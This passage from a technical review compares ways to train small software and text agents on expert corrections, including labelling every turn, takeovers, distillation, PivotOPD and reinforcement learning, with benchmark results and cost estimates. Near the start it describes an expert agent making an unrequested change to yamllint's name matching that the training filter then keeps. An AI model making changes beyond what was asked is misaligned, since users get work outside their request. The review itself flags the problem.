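The expert also makes a mistake during those turns. After it edits the code, its test script still reports a file that yamllint should have skipped. The expert finds that the script passed full paths instead of relative ones, and fixes it. The student is therefore trained on recoveries from both the expert's mistake and its own.

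Some of the expert's steps are not worth copying. Late in the repair, the expert appears to make a change not requested in the bug report, altering how yamllint matches names so that the pattern "ign-trail" also covers a file called ign-trail.yaml. The project's tests still pass, so the filter keeps the trajectory and the student learns the unnecessary change along with the rest.

Under the other procedure, the same repair might begin as follows. The turns here are invented, with β at 0.6:

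| Turn | Coin | What the environment receives | What the student trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expert | The expert searches the code for "ignore" | The same search |
| 2 | Student | The student opens linter.py | The expert opens config.py |
| 3 | Student | The student opens cli.py | The expert opens config.py at the faulty lines |
| 4 | Expert | The expert writes a script that reproduces the fault | The same script |

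At turn 3, the context includes the student's detour into linter.py, and the label shows how to return from it. The student never trains on its decision to open that file. Its rollout also doesn't follow the advice immediately, because the visit to cli.py is sent to the environment instead.

The two procedures therefore treat the text in a trajectory in nearly the same way:

| Text | Labelling every turn | Takeover |
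|---|---|---|
| Instructions and bug report | Read only | Read only |
| Tool output | Read only | Read only |
| The student's reasoning and commands | Read only | Read only |
| Expert turns that the environment received | Trained on | Trained on |
| Expert labels that the environment did not receive | Trained on | None exist |

For the text that counts, both use the cross-entropy loss, which is the logarithmic loss of ordinary fine-tuning:

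loss = −Σ log P(next expert token | context, earlier tokens of the same turn).

The sum runs over all tokens in the expert's turns. If a command has three tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, their product is 0.36 and the loss is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02.

### The benchmark behind the results

Both papers report scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that has lost much of its credibility. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision. Software engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The tests for one problem require a function name that the problem statement never mentions, so many correct solutions fail. OpenAI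 also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes from memory.

About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty. If these could not be solved from the description alone, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 88.6%, Claude Fable 5 95.0% and Claude Mythos 5 95.5%, according to the system cards that R&D World (2026) compiled. Memorised fixes probably account for some of the excess over 84%.

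OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in its place. Ganhotra (2026) reports in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that the recommendation lasted five months. In July 2026, OpenAI found that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI still runs 484 of the older benchmark's tasks but labels the benchmark "Flawed".

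These faults matter less in a comparison between two students that started from the same model, since both are scored on the same broken tests and have had the same exposure to the official fixes. The scores below are useful for that kind of comparison, but they provide little evidence about frontier agents. All the students in both papers are small open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the best of them solves 40% of the tasks, less than half the share that the strongest commercial models solve.

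### Results of labelling every turn

Li and colleagues trained each student in five ways and tested it on SWE-bench Verified and on 100 SWE-Gym tasks kept out of training. Their SWE-bench Verified results cover 466 of the 500 tasks because the other 34, all from one project, would not run on their system.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified, 4B | SWE-bench Verified, 8B | Held-out tasks, 4B | Held-out tasks, 8B |
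|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% | 5% | 2% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% | 8% | 4% |
| Cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% | 15% | 12% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% | 16% | 16% |
| Student opening, expert finish | 24.5% | 27.3% | 16% | 17% |
| Labelling every turn | 27.3% | 29.8% | 17% | 19% |

Labelling every turn came first in all four columns. It beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points (18 tasks) for the smaller student and 3.6 points (17 tasks) for the larger. If the scores are treated as independent, each lead has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so neither is convincing alone. Chance is a less likely explanation because both students showed a lead. The 6.4-point lead over cloning for the larger student is clearer.

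The low scores for reinforcement learning are weak evidence about that method, because Li and colleagues followed an existing recipe and used only 293 tasks of moderate difficulty for it, while the other methods could use all 2,338.

The comparison with cloning has a similar weakness. The cloned student was trained three times on the same 684 demonstrations, while the corrected student had up to 2,560 rollouts, fresh in every round and subject to a looser filter. Some of the corrected student's advantage may come from more varied data and not from corrections. Li and colleagues partly address this by plotting scores against the number of training samples, using the 4-billion-parameter student and a fixed subset of 100 benchmark tasks. The cloned student's score peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%, while the corrected student's rose to 26%. But if the cloned student's additional samples come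 from the same demonstrations, they add no new situations. The paper does not include a better control, which would run the same five rounds with β held at 1, so that the expert took every turn but the amount of data and the filter stayed the same.

The same plots support the argument for a high expert share early on. After 3,000 samples, the corrected student solved 20% of the subset, while the student trained by on-policy distillation solved 13%. The variant with a student opening had also reached 20% by then, although the student produced its early openings alone. This result fits the idea that the expert has to take part in the rollout, but not the idea that it has to alternate with the student.

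The single-switch variant scored 2.8 points lower than turn-by-turn mixing for the smaller student and 2.5 points lower for the larger. These gaps are about one standard error, so a developer who finds a single switch easier to implement has little reason to avoid it.

### Results of takeovers

Lauffer and colleagues ran their main comparison on the 32-billion-parameter student. Each row starts again from the same student:

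| Training data | Trajectories | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.2% |
| Demonstrations | 2,000 | 34.4% |
| Demonstrations | 3,000 | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 demonstrations | 1,922 | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 demonstrations | 2,961 | 40.0% |

The 13% relative improvement over cloning reported in the abstract is the increase from 34.4% to 39.0%, or 23 tasks. Comparing the third row with the last is a stricter test because the number of trajectories is almost equal. Training raised the score by 8.8 points with takeovers and by 4.8 points without them, so a little under half of the gain depends on the corrections. This 4-point difference, or 20 tasks, has a standard error of about 3 points.

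Two further results make a real effect more likely. The mixture of 1,922 trajectories beat 3,000 demonstrations. Takeovers also beat demonstrations for the 7-billion-parameter student, by 14% in relative terms, although its expert was an open model with only 32 billion parameters. The best version of that student, trained on 8,943 trajectories, solved 20.8% of the benchmark. An earlier model of the same size, trained on demonstrations alone, solved 15.2%, but it had only 5,016 trajectories.

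The 40.0% does not show that takeovers are better than labelling every turn, because the student was four times as large as Li and colleagues' larger student, and the expert, tasks and agent software also differed.

### Hiding the student's turns from the loss

Nearly all of the larger student's improvement depended on computing the loss only on the expert's turns. When Lauffer and colleagues included the student's turns as well, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 31.8%, close to its starting score, instead of 40.0%. The 8.2-point difference is nearly three times its standard error.

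In the yamllint trajectory, an unmasked loss would raise the probability of every step in the first 29 turns, including the student's third pass through linter.py. The tests pass because of what the expert did later, but fine-tuning without a mask would train the student to imitate every turn equally. The student would learn to get stuck and then wait for an expert, who will not be available in deployment.

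Lauffer and colleagues found similar evidence in a related experiment, where they trained on rollouts that the student had completed entirely by itself and that had passed the tests. The larger student became much worse, while the smaller one hardly changed. Masking also made no difference to the smaller student, which scored 17% with or without it on SWE-bench Lite, another set of tasks from the same source. The paper does not explain why size should matter. Since masking adds no overhead and did not harm either student, it is the safer default.

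When the expert labels every turn, an expert turn replaces each student turn in the loss, so there is no need to decide whether to train on the student's turns. A developer still has to check that the training software masks the student's turns correctly, because many programs for fine-tuning on conversations treat everything the agent wrote as a target and cannot distinguish the student's turns from the expert's.

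### Removing repetitive trajectories

Keeping only trajectories that pass the tests also doesn't filter out enough repetition. Some training tasks are so easy that an agent can read the same files for dozens of turns and still solve them. The resulting trajectories contain many nearly identical actions, which all push the weights in the same direction, so a few such trajectories can have a large influence.

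Lauffer and colleagues therefore discard any trajectory with three identical actions or 20 file-reading commands in a row. For the larger student, these rules removed only 45 trajectories (3.6%), all but two for repeated reading. That student scored 40.0% with the filter and 36.4% without it. For the smaller student, the rules removed 260 trajectories (8.5%). It scored 17% on SWE-bench Lite with the filter and 11% without it, compared with 13.3% before training. The effect on the larger student is only slightly bigger than its standard error, but the effect on the smaller one suggests that the problem is real.

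The filter matters even though the loss ignores the student's turns, possibly because the expert continues the student's pattern. The smaller student's expert was itself an open model of a kind that often falls into loops, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet began its part of the yamllint repair by reading two more blocks of the same file.

Taken literally, the rule about file reading would remove the yamllint repair, which contains well over 20 file-reading commands in a row. Lauffer and colleagues present this repair as an example from their training data, so they may have applied the rule differently from how they describe it. Filtering on the whole trajectory can discard the rollouts in which the expert rescues a student from a long stall. A developer who masks the student's turns could apply the two rules to the expert's turns alone. This would keep those rollouts and still remove ones in which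 the expert loops, though neither paper tests it.

### Mixing corrections with demonstrations

In early experiments, Lauffer and colleagues found that takeovers and demonstrations together worked better than either alone. They mixed the two in equal numbers for most runs with the larger student, and added 1,000 of the original Claude demonstrations to every data set for the smaller student.

The masking probably explains this. A turn counts towards the loss only if the expert has already taken over, and the takeover happens at a random turn. The third turn of a task therefore counts in only about one takeover in ten, whereas the thirty-first counts in nearly all the takeovers that run that long. A student trained only on takeovers would get plenty of practice finishing a repair but very little starting one, and demonstrations supply those early turns. They may also keep the student from forgetting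 what it previously learned from them, which is probably why the smaller student needed some of its original training data back.

Demonstrations and takeovers need not be mixed in equal shares. Doubling the demonstrations from about 1,000 to 2,000 while keeping the 961 takeovers raised the score from 39.0% to 40.0%, a difference of five tasks, which is too small to show that the extra data helped. Lauffer and colleagues also excluded tasks that the larger student had already trained on, because they had found that many trajectories from a single task made the student worse.

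Labelling every turn requires fewer separate demonstrations because the first round consists of demonstrations, the expert still takes most turns in later rounds, and the opening turns of every rollout receive labels.

### Rounds, and corrections that go stale

Each correction addresses a situation that a particular version of the student reached. Once training has taught the yamllint student to stop rereading files, it no longer reaches turn 29 with nothing done, so the expert's label for that situation, though still correct, is of little further use. The student may now make a different mistake, such as editing the wrong function at turn 15, which the data don't cover.

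Lauffer and colleagues collected takeovers from one fixed version of each student and trained on them once. They note that the student's part of the data drifts away from its current behaviour even during this training, and suggest collecting in several rounds or continuously. Their student improved by almost 9 points, so its failures after training were probably somewhat different from those the expert had corrected. The drift may not matter for a student that changes only slightly in a single round.

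The procedure by Li and colleagues limits this problem by using five rounds, so no batch comes from a student more than one round old. But the student makes three passes over each batch, and by the end it differs somewhat from the version that produced the batch. Smaller batches would reduce this difference, but the developer would have to switch between running agents and training more often.

Neither paper reports a test that varied only the number of rounds, so they offer a precedent for using five but don't show that five is best. An extra round can also make the student worse, as LEAP's second round did on ALFWorld, so a developer should keep the best version from any round, as in DAgger.

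The divergence between student and expert is a poor signal for when to stop. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, it levelled off at about 0.10 after roughly 3,000 samples, when the 4-billion-parameter student solved 12% of the held-out tasks and 20% of the benchmark subset. Further rounds barely changed the divergence but raised the two scores to 17% and 26%.

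## Training recovery directly, and the rival methods

Labelling and takeovers teach recovery only if the rollouts happen to contain the student's real mistakes. PivotOPD, which He and colleagues developed from their ALFWorld replays, searches for those mistakes and trains the student on the turns that follow them. It also uses the two main rivals to corrections, on-policy distillation and group-based reinforcement learning. Both train the student on text it wrote itself, which rarely includes a good action after a mistake.

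### One formula for four methods

Li and colleagues describe cloning, corrections, distillation and reinforcement learning with a single formula. Each method collects contexts s and actions a, gives every pair a weight w, and adjusts the student to increase the average of

w(s, a) · log P(a | s),

where P is the student's probability. During the update, the contexts, actions and weights count as fixed data. The methods then differ in three choices:

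| Method | Whose contexts | Whose actions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The expert's | The expert's | 1 |
| Corrections | Those of rollouts that student and expert share | The expert's | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | The student's | The student's | How much better the rollout did than expected |
| On-policy distillation | The student's | The student's | log (expert's probability / student's probability) |

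The usual group-based method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The student attempts the same task several times, often eight. Each attempt's weight is its result minus the group's average, usually divided by the spread. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, two successes in eight attempts give an average of 0.25. Before any division, every token in the successful attempts gets a weight of +0.75 and every token in the failed ones gets −0.25, whether or not it affected the outcome. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the student learns nothing from the task. This happens in about 66% of groups for a student that succeeds 5% of the time, and in 92% for one that succeeds 1% of the time.

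Distillation gives each token its own weight. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the expert gives it 0.05, the weight is ln(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and the update makes that token less likely. Even a failed rollout of 5,000 tokens supplies 5,000 weights, and nobody has to check the result.

### Forward and reverse KL with two actions

Take the ALFWorld agent that should heat an egg but has picked up a tomato. Suppose it has only two options:

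| Next action | Expert's probability | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Put the tomato down | 0.9 | 0.001 |
| Put the tomato in the microwave | 0.1 | 0.999 |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence can measure this disagreement in two directions. The reverse KL, which on-policy distillation normally uses, averages over the student's choices:

0.001 · ln(0.001/0.9) + 0.999 · ln(0.999/0.1) ≈ 2.29.

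The forward KL averages over the expert's:

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.001) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.999) ≈ 5.89.

Both are zero when student and expert agree, but they push the student towards agreement with very different force. A language model gives each option a score and converts the scores into probabilities. According to the gradient formulas in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), a training step raises the score of the right action in proportion to

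- forward KL: expert − student = 0.9 − 0.001 = 0.899
- reverse KL: student · [ln(expert/student) + reverse KL] = 0.001 · (6.80 + 2.29) ≈ 0.009.

The forward push is about 100 times as strong as the reverse push. If the student's probability were one in a million, the forward push would stay at 0.9 and the reverse push would shrink to about 0.000016.

Sampling makes matters worse because distillation programs often estimate the reverse KL from the student's own outputs. About three-quarters of the small push toward the right action comes from the one sample in a thousand in which the student puts the tomato down, and a group of eight attempts has only a 0.8% chance of including such a sample. The expert, by contrast, would choose that action nine times out of ten. Fine-tuning on a single expert action is a one-sample estimate of the forward KL, so a correction raises the right action's probability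 at once, even if the expert's probabilities are unknown. *D²-OPD* (2026) uses the forward KL for the same reason.

He and colleagues observed the problem in ALFWorld. After 120 steps of on-policy distillation, an 8-billion-parameter student failed 56% of held-out tasks, down from 79%, but failures after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%. The median probability of the mistaken action dropped from 0.999 to below 0.00001. The right action became ten orders of magnitude more likely, but its probability stayed below 1% at every pivotal turn. The student had learned to avoid one wrong action without learning the right one, and it again failed about 70% of the tasks it had previously lost at a pivotal mistake.

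The expert in this run was a copy of the student, prompted with advice drawn from the student's earlier rollouts. A stronger expert might have done better, but it would still have scored only the student's own actions, so the weak push would have remained.

### Which loss makes the better student

The choice between forward and reverse KL is separate from the choice of whose contexts to use. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested all four combinations of student or expert contexts with forward or reverse KL. Forward KL on the student's contexts is DAgger's supervised training step, and reverse KL on the same contexts is on-policy distillation. The student had 0.6 billion parameters, the experts had 4 and 8 billion, and the tasks were mathematics problems without tools.

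On-policy distillation scored higher when it was the only training. With the smaller expert, a student trained on the first 128 tokens of each answer solved 42.7% of the MATH500 benchmark under reverse KL and 34.3% under forward KL. Training on the first 4,096 tokens narrowed the gap, with scores of 47.4% and 46.4%. But the student trained with reverse KL now wrote an average of 8,189 tokens per answer, just under the limit of 8,192, while the one trained with forward KL wrote 2,031.

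The order reversed when the researchers continued with GRPO. The student from long reverse-KL training fell from roughly 45% to about 36%, while the forward-KL student rose from about 40% to 45%. Reverse KL concentrates the student's probability on a few continuations, so reinforcement learning has little variety to work with. Zhao and colleagues also found that a mixture weighted heavily towards forward KL kept most of the accuracy of reverse KL without the runaway length. If these results carry over to agents, a developer who plans to finish with reinforcement learning has a reason to start with corrections, even if distillation scores higher before that final stage.

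Reverse KL has another theoretical weakness. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, proved that moving towards a better expert by reverse KL can make the student worse. Here is an example of the kind they use:

| Answer | Reward | Student's probability | Expert's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
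| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

The expert's average reward is 0.505 and the student's is 0.4. A small reverse-KL step moves probability away from the mediocre answer, where the two disagree most, and about two-thirds of it goes to the bad answer, so the average reward falls. A forward-KL step moves all three probabilities straight towards the expert's, so the reward rises. The proof covers an idealised update, and the guarantee for forward KL assumes that the student can make that move.

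Agrawal and colleagues' training method, DistIL, uses forward KL over the student's contexts. On science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 76.1% with DistIL and 73.0% with a method based on reverse KL. DistIL also attributes later disagreements to the early tokens that cause them, so the direction of the KL may not explain the whole gain. None of the tasks involved an agent using tools.

Forward KL also has a drawback. As *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates, a student that cannot reproduce the expert exactly spreads its probability over everything the expert might do, and also over combinations the expert would avoid. A small agent could end up mixing two sound repair strategies into one that doesn't work. An agent trained with reverse KL would tend to settle on one of the two.

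### How PivotOPD works

PivotOPD uses reverse KL to discourage the mistake and forward KL to teach the recovery. One training step runs as follows:

1. The student attempts each task eight times, and the results supply GRPO weights.
2. The expert reads every rollout with its outcome, picks up to five turns where the student may have gone wrong (two in search tasks), and names a better action for each. A turn counts as pivotal if the student did something else.
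3. A frozen copy of the student receives the context of that turn plus a hint. The hint names the expert's action as a reasonable approach and tells the copy to reason towards it in its own words.
4. For the preventive loss, the copy scores what the student actually wrote, once with the hint and once without. Each token's weight is the difference between the two log probabilities, so text that led to the tomato becomes less likely.
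5. For the recovery loss, the mistake stands. The expert reads the situation after it and names the best next action. The hinted copy writes a complete turn that ends in this action, and the student trains on the turn without seeing the hint.
6. If the method trains a second recovery turn, the software replays all earlier actions in a copy of the environment and executes the recovery action. The expert then names the next one.
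7. A single update combines the GRPO weights with both losses.

The expert only has to name actions, so the method doesn't need the expert's token probabilities, and the training text keeps the student's own style of reasoning. The software discards any turn that mentions the hint.

In the tomato example, suppose the hint raises the probability of putting the tomato down from 0.001 to 0.9. The method caps each token's weight at 5, so a result proved by He and colleagues guarantees a push of at least 4.5 on that action's score. The same kind of comparison on the student's own samples gives an average push of 0.009.

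### What PivotOPD achieved

He and colleagues trained student models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, using expert models with 30 and 122 billion. The table shows average success rates over three training runs. In "Search", the agent uses a search engine to answer questions from seven collections.

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.7B | ALFWorld, 8B | WebShop, 1.7B | WebShop, 8B | Search, 1.7B | Search, 8B |
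|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 21.3% | 4.6% | 7.0% | 25.6% | 18.4% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 12.4% | 46.7% | 10.1% | 18.2% | 36.8% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 42.7% | 35.3% | 57.0% | 75.0% | 37.7% | 37.5% |
| Best of 13 rival methods | 68.2% | 90.8% | 68.0% | 79.7% | 38.6% | 45.6% |
| PivotOPD | 73.7% | 93.0% | 76.6% | 81.9% | 44.5% | 47.4% |

PivotOPD had the highest score in every column, leading by 5.5 to 8.6 points for the smaller student and by about 2 for the larger. Several of the 13 rivals combine distillation with reinforcement learning, but none is cloning, DAgger or a takeover method, so the table does not show whether PivotOPD beats ordinary corrections.

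The gains depended only partly on a stronger expert. When the 8-billion-parameter student served as its own expert, it scored 10.2 points lower on ALFWorld but stayed within 5 points on the other two benchmarks.

The most direct test of recovery used the 72 mistakes from the replay diagnosis. The researchers restored the situation just after each mistake and let several versions of the 8-billion-parameter student continue, eight times each:

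| Training | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 20.3% |
| PivotOPD, preventive loss only | 45.8% |
| PivotOPD | 72.7% |

After training with full PivotOPD, the student recovered more often than before from 60 of the 72 mistakes and did no worse on the other 12. When trained without the recovery loss, it improved on 47 and got worse on 6.

Better recovery raised overall success much less. In tests of the components with the 1.7-billion-parameter student on ALFWorld, the full method scored 73.7% and the preventive loss alone scored 72.5%, although the preventive-only version gave that loss 100 times as much weight. The effect of recovery training varied widely by task type. Success rose from 43.4% to 58.5% on tasks with two objects, but fell from 71.4% to 55.9% on tasks that require looking at an object under a lamp. The net gain may be small because a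 student that makes fewer pivotal mistakes has fewer occasions to recover.

The direction of the KL divergence mattered more. With a reverse-KL recovery loss, the same student scored 64.5%, 9 points below the full method and below the version with no recovery loss. Training with only the recovery loss gave 64.7%, so recovery training did not replace prevention.

The best number of recovery turns was two on ALFWorld and one on WebShop and search. Compared with no recovery turns, these settings raised the best validation score by 5.4 points on ALFWorld, 21.5 on WebShop and 2.4 on search. On WebShop, going from one turn to three lowered the score at the end of training by 7.8 points. Each extra turn adds more recovery text to the update, and two turns on WebShop were stable only at a quarter of the usual weight. ALFWorld tasks may need two turns because they require more steps. He and colleagues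 point out that if a student has a small chance of taking each required action, its chance of finishing is the product of those small chances, and each guided turn removes one of them from the product.

PivotOPD also raised a Nemotron-3.5 student's success on SWE-bench Verified by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for ordinary on-policy distillation from the same expert. For each task with failures, the expert reviewed one failed rollout and corrected only its final action, leaving no later turn on which to practise recovery. The gain therefore came without the recovery loss, whose effect on software repair remains untested.

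### The case for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning requires only a reliable check on the outcome, so the expert's ability doesn't limit the agent's. It also rewards solutions that no expert would have suggested, including ones that suit a small model better than a large one.

Reinforcement learning has beaten learning from an expert in several agent experiments. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student on ALFWorld. GRPO reached 51.1%, close to the 30-billion-parameter expert's 51.8%, while plain on-policy distillation reached 42.7% and offline distillation 38.3%. On WebShop, GRPO equalled the expert at 31.3%, while distillation reached 25.8%. The WebShop expert had itself been trained with GRPO.

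In the SCoRe experiments by Lyu and colleagues, cloning followed by GRPO also did better on mathematics and factual questions than fine-tuning on corrections, but it did worse on longer web research. Li and colleagues got poor results with GRPO in software repair, but those results came from a small set of tasks.

Once a student has caught up with its expert, continuing to imitate can hold it back. *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) combines GRPO with distillation and reduces the expert's influence as the gap between them closes. The student surpassed the expert after that influence was removed, whereas a student trained with a constant amount of distillation levelled off near the expert's score.

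The usual objection to reinforcement learning is that it cannot start when every attempt fails. Agrawal and colleagues confirmed this on 738 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. GRPO did not improve the models they trained. But *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) reports large gains from reinforcement learning on long planning tasks that the model had almost never solved before. The same experiments showed little gain on long tasks when the data contained many poor actions, because a single reward at the end then gives good and bad actions the same credit.

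### The case for distillation

On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token, including in failed rollouts, without needing a reward or new text from the expert. The student also keeps training on behaviour it can produce, which matters when it cannot reproduce the expert's way of working.

Distillation can also produce a student that outperforms its expert. In Chen and colleagues' method, BranchOPD, the student completes one rollout, and the method picks up to three points where the student was uncertain and the expert disagreed with it. The student then tries two new continuations from each point, and the expert scores all of them. On ALFWorld, this raised average success to 56.5%, nearly 5 percentage points above the expert, without any task reward. Choosing the branching points at random gave 48.5%.

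In BranchOPD, the student generates every branch, so the method does not combine distillation with expert corrections, despite its name. It makes moderately unlikely actions easier to find, but for the action with a probability of 0.001, there is only about a 0.2% chance that at least one of two new continuations starts with it.

Distillation also depends on the expert giving sensible scores when the preceding text is poor. Chen and colleagues found that an expert that never repeated itself in its own rollouts could still give repetition high scores when the student's text was already repetitive. They had to add a separate loss that penalises such errors directly. In mathematics, adding this loss alone raised plain distillation's score from 25.8% to 38.9%.

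When the expert knows something the agent can't observe, training on corrections can work worse than imitating whole expert trajectories. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) examines agents that have to find a hidden goal whose location the expert knows. An agent trained with DAgger learns to pick a new direction at each step and wanders, whereas one that imitates whole trajectories at least commits to one place before trying another. The argument comes from general control problems, not from language agents.

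Training on expert actions has usually done well against plain distillation in ordinary agent tasks, as labelling every turn did in software repair. *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (2026) has a 32-billion-parameter expert take five turns from situations reached by a 1.7-billion-parameter student. Across five text environments, including ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, students trained this way succeeded more often and in fewer turns than those trained by other forms of on-policy distillation.

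### Combining the methods

The simplest combination uses one loss for the expert's turns and another for the student's. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) randomly assigns each turn to the expert or the student, as in DAgger. The student learns from its own turns by reverse KL and from the expert's by forward KL, so an expert action that the student was unlikely to take still has its full effect.

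Other combinations bring in the expert only where reinforcement learning has nothing to learn from. In *VH-GPO* (2026), this happens when every rollout in a group has failed. The expert takes over and completes the task, and the software then looks for an earlier point from which the student can finish without help. The student trains on the expert's short run of steps up to that point and on its own successful ending. VH-GPO beat GRPO on both ALFWorld and WebShop, and the additional text was less than 3% of what the student wrote in its ordinary rollouts.

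A takeover works only if the expert can finish the task from that point, but the expert doesn't always need to be good at the whole task. In Zhao and Yu's experiments, a 30-billion-parameter model completed 2.9% of WebShop tasks from the start, but it completed 14% of its takeovers from one student and 32% from another.

A stored solution can also replace a live expert. In *Where to Start, How to Move*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026) replay the opening of a successful trajectory and let the student attempt the rest under GRPO. In their tool-calling tests, starting close to the end worked better than starting further back. The student then gets rewards early, but it practices from a successful opening instead of from its own mistakes, so it gets less training in recovery.

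These results support using expert actions while the student rarely succeeds, and reinforcement learning once it succeeds often enough to produce groups that contain both successes and failures. At a success rate of 20%, only about 17% of groups of eight attempts are all failures. A developer can track the share of all-failure groups during training and reduce the expert's role as it falls.

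## Budgeting for a model expert

A developer who uses a commercial model as the expert pays for every token the model reads and writes, including those that never reach the training data. The same money can buy complete demonstrations, a few takeovers that run to the end of the task, or many short ones. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (Ye et al., 2026) compared these options on three benchmarks. On two of them, takeovers of two or three turns beat further demonstrations and cost less.

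### What the expert's output costs

Ye and colleagues count two costs separately. Inference cost covers everything the expert reads and writes during collection, and training cost covers only the expert text that the student learns from. Discarding takeovers that fail the tests lowers the training cost but not the inference cost, because the expert has already done the work.

The inference cost is a sum over all the expert's turns:

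cost = fresh input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price.

Providers charge less for cached input, which is text they have recently processed and stored. Ye and colleagues assume it costs a tenth of the normal input price.

Suppose the expert takes over when the context is 40,000 tokens long. At each turn, it writes 500 tokens and the tool returns 1,500. Prices per million tokens are $1 for fresh input, $0.10 for cached input and $5 for output.

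| Expert turn | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 0 | 500 | $0.0425 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 500 | $0.0085 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 42,000 | 500 | $0.0087 |

The three consecutive turns cost about $0.06 together. Three single turns on three different contexts of that length cost about $0.13, because the expert has to read each context from scratch. The saving comes entirely from caching, without which the three consecutive turns would also cost about $0.13.

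Labeling single turns is expensive only when the turns are scattered. When the expert labels every turn of one rollout, each request starts with the text of the previous one, which the provider can reuse from its cache. A label at this point then costs less than a cent if the cache hasn't expired. This weakens Lauffer's argument for switching only once, at least with providers that cache.

If the takeover runs for 20 turns, it costs about $0.24, as much as four takeovers of three turns. Keeping only takeovers that pass a test would raise the cost of each one that enters the training data to about $0.38 at a 62.3% pass rate and about $2 at 12%, the two rates that Lauffer and colleagues found.

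Estimates that ignore caching can be much too high. Without caching, the 20 turns would cost $1.23. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) estimates that a complete attempt by an expert, at Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates, costs $0.059 on ALFWorld and $0.589 on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that the agent operates by writing code. Neither estimate accounts for caching.

Expert fees can also be the smallest part of the bill. In one of the experiments by Ye and colleagues, 3,000 single expert turns cost $0.67. Training on them and the demonstrations took 15 minutes on a machine with eight H100 processors, worth $5 at the assumed rental price of $20 an hour. (With a human expert, labelling time usually outweighs both.)

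The training measure counts only the expert's tokens, so it understates the training time for short takeovers in long contexts. In the example above, the student has to process more than 40,000 tokens of context to learn from 1,500 expert tokens.

### Short takeovers against more demonstrations

Ye and colleagues first trained a student on demonstrations and let it run each training task to the end. They picked one turn at random from each attempt, restored the context and environment at that point, and had the expert take over for a limited number of turns. They then went back to the original base model and trained it on the demonstrations and all the takeovers, successful or not, computing the loss only on the expert's turns.

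| | HotpotQA | Terminal benchmark | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Answering questions by searching Wikipedia | Command-line work | Household chores in text |
| Turn limit in collection | 5 | 32 | 50 |
| Student | Qwen2.5, 3B | Qwen3, 8B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B |
| Expert | Qwen3, 235B | GLM-4.6 | Qwen3, 8B, trained on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning |
| Demonstrations for the initial student | 1,000 | 1,520 | 1,024 |
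| Takeovers | 3,000 | 760 | 2,048 |
| Test tasks | 7,405 | 70 | 134 |

In one command-line task, the expert took over for three turns to fix the student's mistake. The task was to save a list of file names without the leading "./". The student repeated this requirement in its plan but ran a command that left the prefix in. The expert saw the prefix in the saved file, corrected the command, checked the file and confirmed that the task was complete. The expert's demonstration of the same task used the right command from the start, so it contained no error to repair.

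The baselines were students cloned on larger sets of demonstrations. The next table shows the shortest takeovers that gave a clear gain over the initial student. Gains are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column compares expert costs with those of the best cloned student.

| Benchmark | Takeover length | Gain over the initial student | Gain over the best cloned student | Expert cost saved |
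|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Up to 2 turns | 1.55 (1.19 to 1.91) | 0.50 (0.14 to 0.86) | 20.4% |
| Terminal benchmark | Up to 3 turns | 7.65 (1.77 to 13.65) | 5.43 (0.43 to 10.41) | 82.7% |
| ALFWorld | To the end | 3.96 (1.45 to 6.53) | 1.12 (−1.49 to 3.82) | 4.9% |

The HotpotQA result is small but precisely measured. On ALFWorld, takeovers of up to five turns did not clearly improve even on the initial student, and full takeovers did not clearly beat the best cloned student.

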